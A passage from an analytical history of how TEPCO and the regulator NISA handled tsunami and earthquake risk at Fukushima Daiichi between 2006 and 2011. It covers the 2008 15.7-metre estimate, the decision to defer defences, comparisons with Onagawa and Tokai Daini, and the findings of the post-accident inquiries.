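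The society's subcommittee reported its results in *Research for Developing Precise Tsunami Evaluation Methods* (2007), with the Pacific coast of north-eastern Japan as its trial case. It used a logic tree, which gives each competing expert opinion its own branch. On one branch, tsunami earthquakes could occur anywhere along the trench, and on another, only in particular areas. Analysts calculate how often a wave would exceed a given height on each branch, then combine the results according to the weight experts give each opinion.

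Suppose half the experts think the trench off Fukushima can produce such an earthquake, with an annual chance of 0.2 per cent, and the other half think it cannot. Averaging their opinions gives an annual chance of 0.1 per cent, or once in 1,000 years. That is half the first group's estimate, but a nuclear operator would still have to take it seriously.

TEPCO tried the method on the Fukushima site and presented a paper on it at an international nuclear engineering conference in July 2006. According to *Items to be Considered in Terms of Prevention of Accidents*, TEPCO used the society's analysis to estimate the chance of a tsunami above the design height at around one in 10,000 a year, and concluded that the risk was not high. That conclusion is hard to accept even if the estimate was right. A wave above the design height could disable the low-lying seawater pumps, so tsunamis alone could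 have accounted for all the core damage risk that the advisory group allowed.

Greenpeace International's *Lessons from Fukushima* reports that TEPCO's team put the chance of a tsunami of six metres or more at 10 per cent over 50 years, or about 0.2 per cent a year. That is about 20 times the rate in the government's inquiry, for nearly the same height. Greenpeace's version deserves some caution, because the group campaigns against nuclear power and dates the findings to 2007, a year later than TEPCO's paper. But a large spread in the estimates is not surprising, since TEPCO acknowledged that the results differed significantly depending on which experts took part.

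The Diet commission accused TEPCO of using probability selectively, and a good deal of evidence supports the charge. TEPCO maintains that the probabilistic method was still experimental in 2011 and unfit for setting a plant's design height. If so, it was also unfit for showing that the risk was low, yet TEPCO used it to draw that conclusion. This doesn't prove that anyone adjusted the weights to get a convenient answer, and TEPCO did publish its trial. Its fault was to take the low estimate as reassurance while treating the uncertainty as a reason to wait.

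### The flooding study and the guideline of 2006

While the probability work continued, NISA examined what would happen if the sea flooded the site. The Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004 had flooded seawater pumps at the Madras nuclear plant in India, and American regulators had found plants that were vulnerable to flooding from inside. From January to July 2006, NISA and its technical support organisation ran a study group on flooding, which the utilities and their federation attended as observers.

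TEPCO's *Study Group on Flooding and actions taken in response* (2012) describes the exercise. The group assumed that water stood one metre above ground level and did not drain away. It concluded that the water would enter the buildings through openings and submerge the generators and other equipment, which would stop working. The group did not assess how likely such a wave was, as TEPCO later stressed. That point is fair, since the study gave nobody grounds to expect a flood, but a company that later calculated a wave above ground level would already know from the study that the plant could lose its power.

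A trainee at TEPCO's head office used Unit 5 of Fukushima Daiichi as an example to work out the effects of successively higher tsunamis and possible countermeasures. Nobody seriously evaluated these measures in 2006, because the company believed that the JSCE method already contained enough margin. In 2013, TEPCO judged that some of them would still be useful.

In September 2006 the Nuclear Safety Commission revised its earthquake safety guideline and included tsunamis in it. A plant's safety functions now had to survive any tsunami that could appropriately be assumed to occur during the plant's life, even an "extremely rare" one. NISA ordered utilities to re-examine their existing plants against the new guideline, in what was known as the backcheck. The guideline contained no test for deciding which rare tsunamis were appropriate to assume. TEPCO complained about this with some justification,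 because a company could not tell in advance what the reviewers would demand. But a requirement to protect against extremely rare tsunamis plainly covers more than a repeat of the largest one on record, and an earthquake expected once in 500 years is not too rare to fall under it.

At a meeting about the backcheck, NISA told the utilities' federation that utilities could evaluate tsunamis by the JSCE method. It also warned that a higher wave might knock out the low-lying seawater pumps and damage reactor cores, and it asked for specific measures at plants with little margin. The federation was to pass this on to each company's top managers. TEPCO says it informed the general manager of its nuclear division, and it points out that NISA had not mentioned flooded buildings. The request was only verbal, and NISA had approved the method that produced the small margin. Still, the regulator had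 told TEPCO that its plant might need protection beyond the accepted height. The Japanese National Diet's inquiry found that both NISA and TEPCO knew from 2006 that a tsunami reaching site level could cut off all power.

### The calculation of 2008

TEPCO's final backcheck report had to cover tsunamis using the latest knowledge. The company had compared its design height with the tsunamis that two prefectures used for disaster planning. Fukushima Prefecture's assumptions gave about 5 metres at the plant and those of neighbouring Ibaraki gave 4.7 metres, both below the design height. TEPCO had not yet dealt with the long-term evaluation, and its civil engineering survey group, which was responsible for tsunami assessment, feared that reviewers would delay the backcheck if the company had no answer to it.

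The group consulted outside experts. One said he could not rule out a powerful earthquake along the trench off Fukushima and thought TEPCO should take it into account. Another said that whether to design for one was a difficult question. The group then arranged a trial calculation so that managers could discuss a specific tsunami height. A TEPCO subsidiary produced the estimate, according to The Asahi's *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction*, a newspaper report on a later lawsuit. TEPCO's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Analysis Report (Interim Report)* dates the work to April and May 2008, but the company's 2013 account dates it to between March and July.

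Nobody had made a fault model for the trench off Fukushima, so the engineers took the model of the 1896 Sanriku earthquake and placed it there. Of the available models, it would be the most severe for the plant. The choice followed the long-term evaluation, which implied that an earthquake like the one in 1896 could also happen further south.

The simulated tsunami reached 8.4 to 10.2 metres in front of the plant's water intakes. Water can climb higher as it runs up onto land, and it reached 15.7 metres on the south side of the ground where Units 1 to 4 stood. That ground was at 10 metres, so the water would have been 5.7 metres deep. All heights below are in metres above the local reference level.

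| What the height refers to | Height |
|---|---|
| Design-basis tsunami in the 1966 application | 3.122 |
| Ground at the seawater pumps | 4 |
| TEPCO's result by the JSCE method, 2002 | 5.4 to 5.7 |
| Calculation of 2008, in front of the water intakes | 8.4 to 10.2 |
| Ground at the main buildings of Units 1 to 4 | 10 |
| Ground at the main buildings of Units 5 and 6 | 13 |
| Tsunami of 2011 near the tide gauge, estimated afterwards | about 13 |
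| Calculation of 2008, south side of Units 1 to 4 | 15.7 |
| Flood of 2011 around Units 1 to 4 | about 11.5 to 15.5, in places 16 to 17 |

The 15.7-metre estimate was close to the height of the 2011 flood partly by coincidence. The 2011 earthquake broke an area about 500 kilometres long and 200 wide, roughly ten times the area in the 1896 model, and its tsunami was higher along the front of the plant than the engineers had calculated. They had not predicted that event, but they had found that a smaller earthquake, which a government body considered possible, could also put several metres of water around the reactor buildings.

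TEPCO has given several reasons for distrusting the number. One is that the 1896 model had a magnitude of 8.3, whereas the evaluation had specified 8.2. The extra 0.1 means about 40 per cent more seismic moment. A rough calculation, which assumes that the smaller earthquake had less slip on the same fault and that water levels fell in proportion, still puts the flood south of the units at about 11 metres. Water would still have covered the ground around the buildings, though less deeply.

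Employees involved in the work told the company's investigators after the accident that they had thought 15.7 metres unrealistic. In its more moderate 2013 account, TEPCO stated that it could not verify the technical basis of the result. The employees' recollections are weak evidence on their own, because investigators collected them when the company had every reason to show that nobody had foreseen the flood. The model was borrowed and the scientific question was open, so an engineer could honestly have doubted the 15.7-metre figure, but it is much harder to see how the exercise could have left anyone confident that 5.7 metres was high enough.

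The engineers presented the result on 10 June 2008 to Sakae Muto, the deputy chief nuclear officer, and Masao Yoshida, who headed the department responsible for the survey group. Muto and his subordinates asked for more detail on the hazard and on ways to lower the water level on the site. The group reported back on 31 July. Muto decided to ask the JSCE to study the question before TEPCO committed to any defences, and the company kept using the existing method in the meantime.

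Muto and Yoshida reported this to Ichiro Takekuro, the chief nuclear officer, who agreed to it in August, according to The Asahi. At a meeting in February 2009, the chairman, Tsunehisa Katsumata, and the president, Masataka Shimizu, heard that a tsunami of about 14 metres could hit the plant. In the two years between that meeting and the accident, TEPCO built no defence against a wave of that height. NISA received the result of the calculation on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami.

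## Waiting for a new standard, 2008 to 2011

On 10 June 2008, TEPCO's tsunami specialists took their 15.7-metre estimate to Sakae Muto, wanting his approval for new defences. Judges later reconstructed the meeting from slides and testimony in an appeal judgment, available on the Courts of Japan website. The meeting lasted more than an hour and a half. Staff from the departments that would have to do the work also attended, including those responsible for buildings and for protecting equipment against earthquakes. The estimated height surprised both Muto and these staff.

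The specialists had sketched two ways to keep the water out. Because water piles up against a vertical barrier, they calculated that it would rise to about 20 metres in front of a wall, which would have to be about 10 metres tall on the 10-metre ground. A breakwater out at sea would reduce that to about 3 metres, but it would need official permits, and nobody had yet worked out which ones. TEPCO later put the cost of an embankment at several tens of billions of yen. Kingston (2022), in *Contesting Fukushima*, puts a 15-metre wall at $1 billion, roughly 100 billion yen at the time, and reports that the company thought this excessive. Both figures are rough, because the engineers had only outline studies.

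The engineer who led the presentation wanted to build defences, and he argued mainly from the backcheck. Some of the experts behind the long-term evaluation would also review TEPCO's report for NISA, so he thought a report that ignored their forecast could not pass. When Muto questioned him, he conceded that the forecasters had given no clear grounds for the forecast and that there was no particular seismological reason to use the 1896 earthquake as the model. But nobody could rule it out. In a 2004 survey for the JSCE, seismologists gave an average weight of 60 per cent to the view that a tsunami earthquake could strike anywhere along the trench, and 40 per cent to the view that none would strike off Fukushima.

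Muto also saw a graph of how often tsunamis of different heights would reach the plant. In *TEPCO and its governance*, a chapter in a private commission's review ten years after the accident, Okuyama reads the graph as showing that a tsunami would exceed the design height about once in 1,000 years and the 10-metre ground level once in tens of thousands of years.

The first figure was more urgent, because such a wave could disable the seawater pumps and the rate was ten times the IAEA advisory group's target for core damage. The second figure was within the target, but the engineers pointed out that TEPCO already designed for earthquake shaking about that rare. On 23 July one of them, Makoto Takao, told colleagues from other nuclear operators that this was why he was trying to get the forecast accepted inside the company.

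The appeal judges objected to comparing such figures with safety targets and considered the method not yet ready for practical use. A graph of wave heights is only the first of three steps in a risk assessment. Analysts must then work out how buildings and equipment would respond, and whether the failures would cause core damage. The objection to the comparison is fair for the seawater pumps, since losing them does not inevitably melt a core. It is weaker for a flood above ground level because, as Okuyama argues, core damage was close to certain in that case, so the last two steps would hardly lower the estimated risk.

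### The decision of 31 July

In June, Muto postponed the decision and asked for more detail on the hazard, a list of the permits a breakwater would need, and a parallel study of how to protect equipment. On 31 July he referred the forecast to the JSCE and kept the existing design height while waiting for the society's answer.

Takao testified ten years later that he had not expected this and had "lost heart". His group manager, Toshiaki Sakai, regarded the decision as "buying time". Toshimichi Kaneto, who worked under Takao, was fairly sure the JSCE would still conclude that a sizeable tsunami was possible, because nothing in the science contradicted the forecast. He assumed TEPCO would still build something, only a little later. All three were speaking after the disaster, and may have remembered being more convinced than they were. But their group kept pressing for defences in 2009, which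 suggests they were convinced at the time.

Their superiors were sceptical of the number. Masao Yoshida, the head of the department, told government investigators, "Academics can say it's possible as much as they like". He did not think the forecast was firm enough to design for, though he also called himself almost an amateur in the subject. His deputy, Kazuhiko Yamashita, told prosecutors that he had thought it unrealistic to build defences against such a height. According to Okuyama, Yamashita also admitted that there had been no particular scientific grounds for overruling the specialists.

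TEPCO had a reasonable case for consulting the JSCE. In March 2003, the government's earthquake headquarters had rated its confidence in its forecast a C, the third of four grades, both for where tsunami earthquakes might strike and for how likely they were. The JSCE had written the method that NISA accepted. Nobody had made a fault model for the trench off Fukushima, so a wall based on a model borrowed from elsewhere might be too low or needlessly high.

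Those are good reasons to study how high a wall should be before building it, but they don't justify doing nothing in the meantime. If the specialists were right that almost any answer would call for some protection, the study could change the size of the works but not the need for them. The JSCE was also not an independent judge, given the utilities' part in its tsunami work.

The timetable gave TEPCO another reason to prefer a study. The engineers warned in their slides that no wall could be ready when the final backcheck report fell due in June 2009, and that the company would have to decide how to present its results. If TEPCO adopted the higher figure, it would have to tell the public that a running plant did not meet it. Fukushima Daiichi and its sister plant, Fukushima Daini, generated electricity equal to about 23 per cent of the demand in TEPCO's area in 2008. TEPCO's 2013 self-examination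 acknowledges that people in the company believed announcing a new risk could bring excessive demands and a long shutdown, and that there were fears about lawsuits. While the JSCE studied the question, the company could keep using the old height. The slides shown to Muto raised the timing problem, but it is an inference that this influenced him personally.

TEPCO was also slow to begin the study. It sounded out members of the society's tsunami subcommittee in the autumn and winter of 2008 but did not formally commission the work until June 2009, almost eleven months after Muto's decision.

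The wait for the JSCE's study also held up other departments, because only the study could now supply a water level for them to work from. In July 2009 the tsunami specialists proposed a team drawn from several departments, because they knew little about reactors. Sakai took the idea to the manager responsible for the earthquake resistance of equipment, who asked how he could trouble busy manufacturers with a problem that had no agreed water level. Sakai thought the objection was fair.

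Okuyama adds that the specialists had little standing in a division run by reactor engineers and apparently had only two chances to discuss tsunami risk with Muto. Sakai encouraged his staff to take up smoking so that they could meet their superiors in the smoking room.

TEPCO set up a tsunami working group in August 2010, after the person coordinating the issue warned that waiting for the JSCE would cause further delay. The group held its fourth meeting on 14 February 2011, according to the chronology in the district court's judgment in the shareholders' case (Courts of Japan, 2022).

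### Protection that did not depend on the height

A watertight door on a battery room helps against many different floods, while a sea wall may be useless if it is the wrong height. TEPCO had written proposals for measures like watertight doors before it had the 15.7-metre figure. On 16 February 2008, managers met the president, Tsunehisa Katsumata, at one of the monthly meetings that staff called "imperial conferences". In their handout, they warned that the design height might rise to 7.7 metres or more. They proposed keeping spare motors for the seawater pumps as a stopgap, then installing waterproof motors or constructing a building around the pumps. They also proposed sealing doors and the holes where pipes and cables enter the buildings.

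Yamashita told prosecutors that the meeting had approved this approach. The executives denied that anyone had explained it. The appeal judges accepted neither version and concluded that Yamashita had presented the slides, but that nobody had discussed the tsunami part and no decision had followed. Even on that reading, Yamashita had shown the company's top executives a list of modest measures five months before Muto's decision.

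The plant's layout made those measures valuable. According to Okuyama, the emergency generators of Units 1, 3 and 5 and the batteries of Units 1, 2 and 4 were all below ground. None of the main power equipment was above the ground floor. Raising air intakes, sealing rooms, putting a generator on higher ground and storing portable batteries might each have kept some power equipment dry in a flood. Okuyama puts the cost of such measures at other plants between tens of millions and billions of yen, well below the cost of a wall.

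TEPCO accepted much of this in 2013. It wrote that waterproofing the battery rooms or preparing back-up power might have prevented the worst of the release. The Asahi reports that the district court thought TEPCO could have made the main buildings and equipment watertight in about two years. If work had begun in August 2008, it would have finished about seven months before the tsunami. A higher court has since overturned the ruling, and the estimate assumes that planning and permits would have gone smoothly.

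TEPCO says it did not act because its engineers thought only of keeping the sea off the site altogether. They had little practice in asking what would still work if water got in, and they believed that only perfect protection would satisfy the regulator and the neighbouring towns. The company did recalculate its design height under the accepted method in 2009, and by 2011 the figure was 5.7 to 6.1 metres. But it was waiting for that method to change before acting on its much higher estimate.

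### The backcheck and the missing reinforcement

TEPCO could at least claim to meet the tsunami height that NISA accepted, but it fell short of the revised guideline on earthquakes. The plant's original design allowed for ground acceleration of up to 265 gal, about a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity. For the backcheck, TEPCO raised the figure to 600 gal.

In March 2008, TEPCO sent NISA an interim report stating that Unit 5 was safe against the stronger shaking. NISA accepted the report in 2009, although it covered only the reactor building and seven of the many other important items. In June 2009, TEPCO submitted similarly limited reports on the other units. The final reports were officially due that month, but the National Diet's inquiry found that TEPCO had decided on its own to postpone them to January 2016.

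TEPCO's 2012 accident report attributes the delay to workload. An earthquake near the company's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant in July 2007 led NISA to issue further orders, which required more geological surveys. Survey ships and equipment were scarce, and every utility wanted the same few analysts. In December 2008 TEPCO revised its plan without giving a new date for the final report. Two years later, its internal schedule ran from fiscal 2011 to fiscal 2015 (ending in March 2016). TEPCO's account is therefore consistent with the commission's.

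The 2007 earthquake created a great deal of work, which would explain a delay of a year or two, but not why known weaknesses remained. The Diet commission found that TEPCO had learned from the interim assessments that many parts needed reinforcement, and that by March 2011 it had reinforced nothing at Units 1 to 3 to meet the guideline. TEPCO points to other earthquake work at its Fukushima plants, such as strengthening slopes, emergency routes and the ground around seawater ducts. That work was useful, but the guideline also required safety equipment to withstand the shaking.

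TEPCO had not reached the minimum in this period, so the phrase "minimum treated as a ceiling" does not apply. NISA shares the blame because it knew the plant needed reinforcement but left the operators to act on their own initiative. The commission concluded that NISA had tacitly consented to the delay. NISA also kept no records of its instructions on tsunami assumptions and told the public nothing about them, so outsiders could not see how far behind the plant was. A company can stay below a standard for years when the regulator sets a deadline and does not enforce it.

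Nobody has established whether the missing reinforcement contributed to the accident. The shaking on 11 March exceeded even the level assumed under the new guideline. TEPCO and NISA later confirmed that some pipes and supports at Unit 5, the unit in the reassuring interim report, had not met the standard. TEPCO inspected them visually and saw no significant damage, but the commission did not consider a visual inspection enough to rule out such damage.

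TEPCO had left tsunamis out of the interim reports and planned to cover them in the final one. When it postponed the final report to 2016, it removed the only deadline that would have forced it to defend a tsunami height before outside experts.

### The tsunami of 869

Before the JSCE study began, TEPCO obtained a second estimate above its design height. In 869 the Jogan earthquake had sent a tsunami across the plain around Sendai, north of the plant, and geologists were now tracing the sand it had left inland. In December 2008 Kenji Satake, a tsunami researcher on the JSCE's subcommittee, gave TEPCO an unpublished paper with possible fault models. TEPCO used them to calculate a tsunami height of about 7.8 to 8.9 metres in front of the water intakes at its two Fukushima plants.

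At Fukushima Daiichi, water at that height would have stood four to five metres deep over the ground at the seawater pumps but stayed below the main buildings. The estimate was lower than the 15.7 metres calculated in 2008, but harder for TEPCO to dismiss. The 2008 calculation assumed an earthquake where none was on record, whereas the Jogan tsunami had certainly happened, so TEPCO's usual objection that history offered no precedent did not apply.

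TEPCO's better objection was that nobody knew the size or position of the fault. Satake's paper called for surveys of tsunami deposits along the Fukushima coast, and TEPCO carried one out. The company found sand from the Jogan tsunami up to about 4 metres above sea level in the north of the prefecture, but none in the south, between Tomioka and Iwaki. It concluded that the findings did not match the fault model and that more research was necessary. TEPCO deserves credit for the survey, which went beyond what the accepted method required. But missing sand is weak evidence that no wave came, because later erosion and building can remove tsunami deposits.

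TEPCO added the Jogan question to its request to the JSCE in June 2009. NISA demanded the result of the calculation that year, and TEPCO supplied it. From then on, NISA had at least one estimate well above the accepted height, but it ordered no defences. It did not receive the 15.7-metre result until 7 March 2011.

By early 2011 the earthquake headquarters was preparing a second edition of its long-term evaluation, which would include the Jogan evidence. In February a NISA examiner warned Takao that the agency might issue instructions to operators, depending on what the headquarters announced. Takao passed this on to Muto, by then the chief nuclear officer, who told him to stay in close contact with NISA because the impact could be large.

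On 3 March Takao and engineers from other utilities met the officials who ran the headquarters' secretariat. The draft warned that huge tsunamis had repeatedly struck the coast from Miyagi to central Fukushima. TEPCO asked for different wording because readers might conclude that earthquakes like the Jogan one had occurred repeatedly. Within five days, officials had added a sentence saying there was not enough data to tell.

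TEPCO maintains that it only asked for an accurate statement, and the added sentence may well have been accurate. The problem, as Okuyama argues, was that a company with a stake in the matter raised its objection with officials in private. The same objection would have been unremarkable in an open consultation. TEPCO was also trying to soften a public warning when it had built nothing to protect against the higher waves in its own calculations.

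### Lobbying over severe accidents

During the same period, the industry resisted rules that might have limited the damage once water was inside the plant. Measures against severe accidents were still voluntary. In 2010 the regulators began moving to make them compulsory, as other countries were doing. The Diet commission found that the utilities then lobbied aggressively through their federation, the FEPC, to slow the change. The utilities still feared lawsuits, and they also wanted to avoid having to bring existing reactors up to new requirements, known as "backfitting", because this can keep reactors out of operation.

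The lobbying probably did not decide the outcome in March 2011, because a rule first discussed in 2010 would have taken time to pass and utilities would have needed more time to comply. The lobbying is better evidence of attitudes toward safety standards. TEPCO was waiting for others to settle the tsunami standard before it acted, while its federation was working to delay the severe-accident standard.

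American plants already had some of this equipment. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US regulator ordered them to prepare for losing a large part of a plant to fire or explosion. TEPCO found in its 2013 review that these measures closely resembled what its workers improvised in 2011, such as pumping water with fire engines and running instruments from temporary batteries. Fukushima Daiichi had three fire engines but none of the spare batteries it needed, so staff took batteries out of their own cars and drove to hardware shops for more.

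The commission thought the accident might have been preventable if NISA had passed on the American measures and TEPCO had adopted them. TEPCO could also have discovered them without NISA. Its people had visited American plants without noticing the measures, and had missed the significance of references to them in published reports.

### Onagawa and Tokai Daini

Two other operators hit by the 2011 tsunami had the same regulator and the same JSCE method. Tohoku Electric Power ran Onagawa, which is north of Fukushima Daiichi and closer to the epicentre. Japan Atomic Power, partly owned by TEPCO, ran Tokai Daini, to the south. The commonly published heights for the three plants, given below, use slightly different reference levels.

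| Plant | Ground at the main buildings | Tsunami of 2011 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onagawa | 14.8 m, about 1 m lower after the earthquake | about 13 m | No core damage |
| Fukushima Daiichi, Units 1 to 4 | 10 m | about 13 m | Three cores melted |
| Tokai Daini | 8 m | about 5.4 m | Lost some emergency power, no core damage |

Onagawa and Fukushima Daiichi met waves of similar height, and the height of the ground under the buildings explains much of the difference in outcome. Tohoku Electric chose a high site level around 1970, even though it expected a tsunami of only about 3 metres. TEPCO initially expected a similar tsunami but, according to Kingston, cut a 35-metre bluff down to 10 metres to save on construction and on pumping seawater. No rule required either company to choose the height it did. Onagawa therefore shows that an operator could build far above the minimum and still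 run a commercial plant.

Kingston also credits Tohoku Electric's safety culture, but the evidence from 2008 is less favourable. TEPCO's slides for the June meeting noted that Tohoku Electric planned to consult experts on its view that the long-term evaluation need not affect its design height. That view was closer to Muto's than to his engineers'. Tohoku Electric also had less reason to worry, because its plant already stood on high ground. The plant's location had also given the company reason to be cautious. Onagawa is near the Sanriku coast, where the 1896 tsunami was within living memory when the company chose the site, and the JSCE method placed a large earthquake nearby. After the ground sank in the 2011 earthquake, the plant stood above the tsunami by less than a metre.

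Tokai Daini is the closer comparison because its owner, Japan Atomic Power, faced the same forecast in the same year. According to the slides, the company was already working on a response that assumed the forecast was right. In December 2008, four months after TEPCO turned to the JSCE, Japan Atomic Power approved a plan to keep floodwater out of buildings with essential safety equipment. Its engineers had reasoned that severe flooding would disable the systems that shut down, cool and contain the reactor. Builders fitted waterproof doors and barriers between December 2008 and September 2009. The work cost 33 million yen, roughly a thousandth of what TEPCO expected to pay for an embankment.

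This is strong evidence against the idea that the standard prevented TEPCO from acting. Japan Atomic Power bought doors without a new fault model or a conclusion from the JSCE. TEPCO had seconded engineers to the company, so the idea was available to it. TEPCO had also discussed the forecast with Japan Atomic Power's tsunami staff a week before Muto's decision.

The water never reached the level of Tokai Daini's main buildings, so the doors did not save the plant. By most accounts the more important measure was a higher wall around the seawater pumps, which Japan Atomic Power had built after Ibaraki Prefecture published a new tsunami estimate. Workers had not finished sealing the wall when the wave came. The encyclopaedia article *Tōkai Nuclear Power Plant* cites a report of 14 March 2011 that one cooling pump had stopped and two of three diesel generators were out of order, though later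 accounts say only one generator was lost. A second pump kept the reactor cool.

Differences in how careful the companies were don't fully explain the outcomes either. TEPCO's Fukushima Daini, a short way down the coast, had the same managers and used the same accepted method as Fukushima Daiichi, but its staff safely shut down all four reactors without a release of radioactive material. Tokai Daini's buildings stood two metres lower than Fukushima Daiichi's, and a 13-metre wave there would have put about five metres of water against doors that nobody had tested in such a flood.

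## What the investigations concluded, 2011 to 2013

Four inquiries into the accident had reported by the end of July 2012: a private commission in February, TEPCO in June, and the parliamentary and government inquiries in July. By then, hardly anyone disputed that the plant's tsunami defences had been too weak. People still disagreed about why TEPCO, knowing what it did, had left them that way, and in March 2013 the company itself gave a very different answer.

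### Parliament's commission

Parliament created its commission by a law of 30 October 2011. It was the first independent commission in the history of Japan's constitutional government. Kiyoshi Kurokawa, a doctor and former president of the Science Council of Japan, chaired it. The nine other members included a seismologist, a former chief prosecutor and the head of the business association in Okuma, one of the towns beside the plant. The commission could request documents and could ask parliament to use its investigative powers to obtain them.

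In about six months, the National Diet of Japan's commission spent more than 900 hours on hearings and interviews with 1,167 people. It focused on witnesses who had held responsible posts in the government, at TEPCO and among the regulators. Its members visited nuclear plants nine times, including Onagawa and Tokai Daini, and more than 10,000 evacuees answered its survey. It opened all 19 of its meetings to the public and broadcast all but the first.

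The commission did not study Japan's future energy policy, the handling of spent fuel, the restart of other reactors or who should pay if TEPCO could not. It also did not enter the parts of the plant where radiation was dangerous. These gaps matter little for its findings on TEPCO's decisions before the accident, because the evidence for those was documents and testimony, but they matter more for the dispute over earthquake damage at Unit 1, where nobody could inspect the equipment.

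### TEPCO, the ministry and the risk list

The commission attributed the accident to "collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO" and to poor governance by all of them. It traced the root causes to organisations and rules rather than to any individual's competence.

Its central finding about TEPCO is that the company "did not fulfil its responsibilities as a private corporation" but obeyed METI and relied on it, while also working through the utilities' federation, the FEPC, to "take the teeth out of" the regulations. Both were possible because METI promoted nuclear power and also housed the regulator. TEPCO could follow the ministry's policy, let the ministry answer for safety in public, and bargain over the rules in private, without having to decide for itself how much danger it was imposing on its neighbours.

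The state wanted nuclear power and private utilities supplied it, an arrangement the private commission called "privately administered national policy", according to a ten-year review from the International House of Japan (2026). Under this arrangement, each could easily regard the other as responsible for the risks.

TEPCO's deference continued during the accident. On the morning of 14 March 2011, it did not tell the public that pressure was rising in the Unit 3 reactor, because NISA had forbidden the announcement. The prime minister's office had asked only to be told what TEPCO was announcing. This is at best indirect evidence of how managers weighed tsunami warnings before the accident, but it fits the commission's description of a company used to letting officials decide.

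Managers at TEPCO's head office held meetings on the risks to nuclear power production. They discussed the possibility of losing public trust over natural disasters and of reactors running for less of the year, but a severe accident never appeared on their list. TEPCO explained that nuclear safety was the job of the department on site, so managers did not record it at the central meetings.

That explanation makes some sense, since a committee in Tokyo cannot supervise every pump. But plant staff could not approve a wall costing tens of billions of yen. Muto made the 2008 decision at head office, where the risk list left out the event the wall would have prevented.

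TEPCO's own accounts support the commission on this point. In 2012, TEPCO said its risk committees had assumed that day-to-day management was already securing nuclear safety. In its 2013 self-examination, it admitted that its earlier managers had not regarded a severe accident as a management risk, but had regarded safety measures as one because of their cost.

The commission also found that when someone raised the danger of a tsunami, TEPCO considered only whether the issue might shut down reactors or weaken the company's position in lawsuits. "Only" is probably too strong, because TEPCO had raised its seawater pumps. But even the engineers who wanted new defences in 2008 argued mainly that the backcheck would fail without them, presumably because they thought this would persuade their managers.

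The commission argued that sound risk management means acting on a hazard that managers cannot rule out, even before scientists have confirmed the details. TEPCO had instead resorted to "delaying tactics", including alternative scientific studies and lobbying. Taken literally, the commission's principle is too demanding, because hardly any hazard can be ruled out completely. It works better if operators require stronger evidence for more expensive measures. Japan Atomic Power fitted its doors and barriers without waiting for the seismology to be settled. A company could reasonably want firmer evidence before building an embankment, but TEPCO postponed the cheap measures as well as the embankment.

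### "Autonomously"

NISA knew that Fukushima Daiichi needed earthquake reinforcement, but it did not demand the work and stated that the operator should act "autonomously". This sounds like the IAEA's principle that the operator bears prime responsibility for safety. A regulator can use that principle to avoid its own duty by telling the operator to deal with a problem without enforcing a deadline or inspecting the result. If the operator does nothing, it has broken no order, and the regulator has not had to announce that an unsafe plant is running. The operator can later point out that the regulator knew and did not object. The Diet commission concluded that the regulators had avoided their responsibilities by letting operators apply rules voluntarily, and that NISA's failure to demand action and TEPCO's failure to act together amounted to negligence.

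The government's own inquiry, which had also questioned the seismologists, gave a more useful account of how operators and regulators should divide responsibility. The cabinet set it up on 24 May 2011, and it interviewed 772 people, according to the Investigation Committee on the Accident at Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations' *Executive Summary of the Final Report* (2012). In *Wrap-up and Recommendations*, the closing chapter of the full report, the committee wrote that operators bear the prime responsibility and should take the necessary measures on their own initiative, while the regulator should urge them to do so and then verify the measures. Deferring to the operator's responsibility becomes an excuse if the regulator doesn't check that the work has been done.

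The two inquiries explained NISA's passivity differently. Parliament's commission called it a typical case of regulatory capture, in which oversight of an industry effectively ceases, and blamed a lack of expertise and a "cozy relationship" with the operators. The government's committee put more weight on overwork. NISA, created only in 2001, spent much of its first decade on immediate problems, such as TEPCO's falsified inspection records in 2002 and the 2007 earthquake near Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, and neglected longer-term work on severe accidents.

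These explanations are compatible, because an agency with too few specialists depends on the industry for technical arguments. But NISA still exercised some oversight. It ordered the backcheck, warned about the seawater pumps in 2006 and demanded TEPCO's calculation of the Jogan tsunami. Its usual failing was not insisting on a solution after it had identified a problem.

NISA also had its own reasons for resisting stronger rules. In 2006 the Nuclear Safety Commission considered adopting a new IAEA policy of immediately evacuating everyone within three to five kilometres of a plant if a large release threatened. NISA objected vehemently. It was convinced that a reactor containment vessel would not fail in Japan, and it had been telling residents that no major accident would happen, so a new evacuation zone would be awkward to explain. Its director general, Kenkichi Hirose, reportedly told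 the commissioners over lunch to "let sleeping dogs lie", and the commission dropped the plan.

According to the committee, the regulator in this episode did not need pressure from TEPCO to resist a stricter standard. It had promised the public that the plants were safe, and a stricter standard would have cast doubt on that promise. The utilities feared that compulsory severe-accident measures would raise the same doubt, so the two sides could weaken a rule without either corrupting the other.

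The Diet commission did not trust the regulator or the operators to reform themselves. It recommended a permanent parliamentary committee to supervise the regulator, and a system in which operators would monitor one another. It also wanted new rules to apply to old reactors, with criteria for closing those that could not comply.

### The American measures known as B.5.b

Section B.5.b of the order that the US regulator issued after the 2001 attacks required nuclear plants to prepare for a large fire or explosion. Plants had to have ways to cool the reactor core and the spent fuel and to keep the containment working. The regulator was concerned about aircraft and terrorists, but the measures did not depend on what had caused the damage, so they were equally relevant to a flood.

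The Diet commission blamed NISA for not passing these measures on and saw this as part of a negative attitude to knowledge from abroad. TEPCO's account gives this criticism some support. In 2009 the American regulator asked the company to assess the impact of an aircraft crash, and TEPCO's manager for reactor safety asked NISA about this but received no information.

However, TEPCO also acknowledged that it had been content to do what the authorities asked. After the 2001 attacks, it tightened security on NISA's instructions but went no further because it believed terrorism would not occur in Japan. It ended a study of accidental air crashes once it concluded that the spent fuel pool would survive and that a crash was unlikely. Nobody went on to ask how staff would cool a reactor if much of the plant were lost, although they could have done so without access to any secret American document.

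The commission thought these measures might have prevented the accident, whereas TEPCO said only that they might have slowed it and lessened it somewhat. Judging by when core damage began, TEPCO could be right about Unit 1 and the commission about Units 2 and 3. By TEPCO's analysis, core damage at Unit 1 began little more than three hours after the tsunami, which left hardly any time to clear debris and connect a pump. Core damage at Units 2 and 3 began much later.

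Preparation could have made a large difference at those units. According to the Investigation Committee, staff at Unit 3 shut down the emergency cooling pump before another source of water was ready, and no water reached the reactor for more than six hours. On the evening of 11 March, Masao Yoshida, by then the plant's superintendent, had told staff to look into pumping water from fire engines. No emergency team thought this was its job, so little happened until early the next morning. A company that had taken B.5.b seriously would have assigned and practised the task.

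### Imagination and probability

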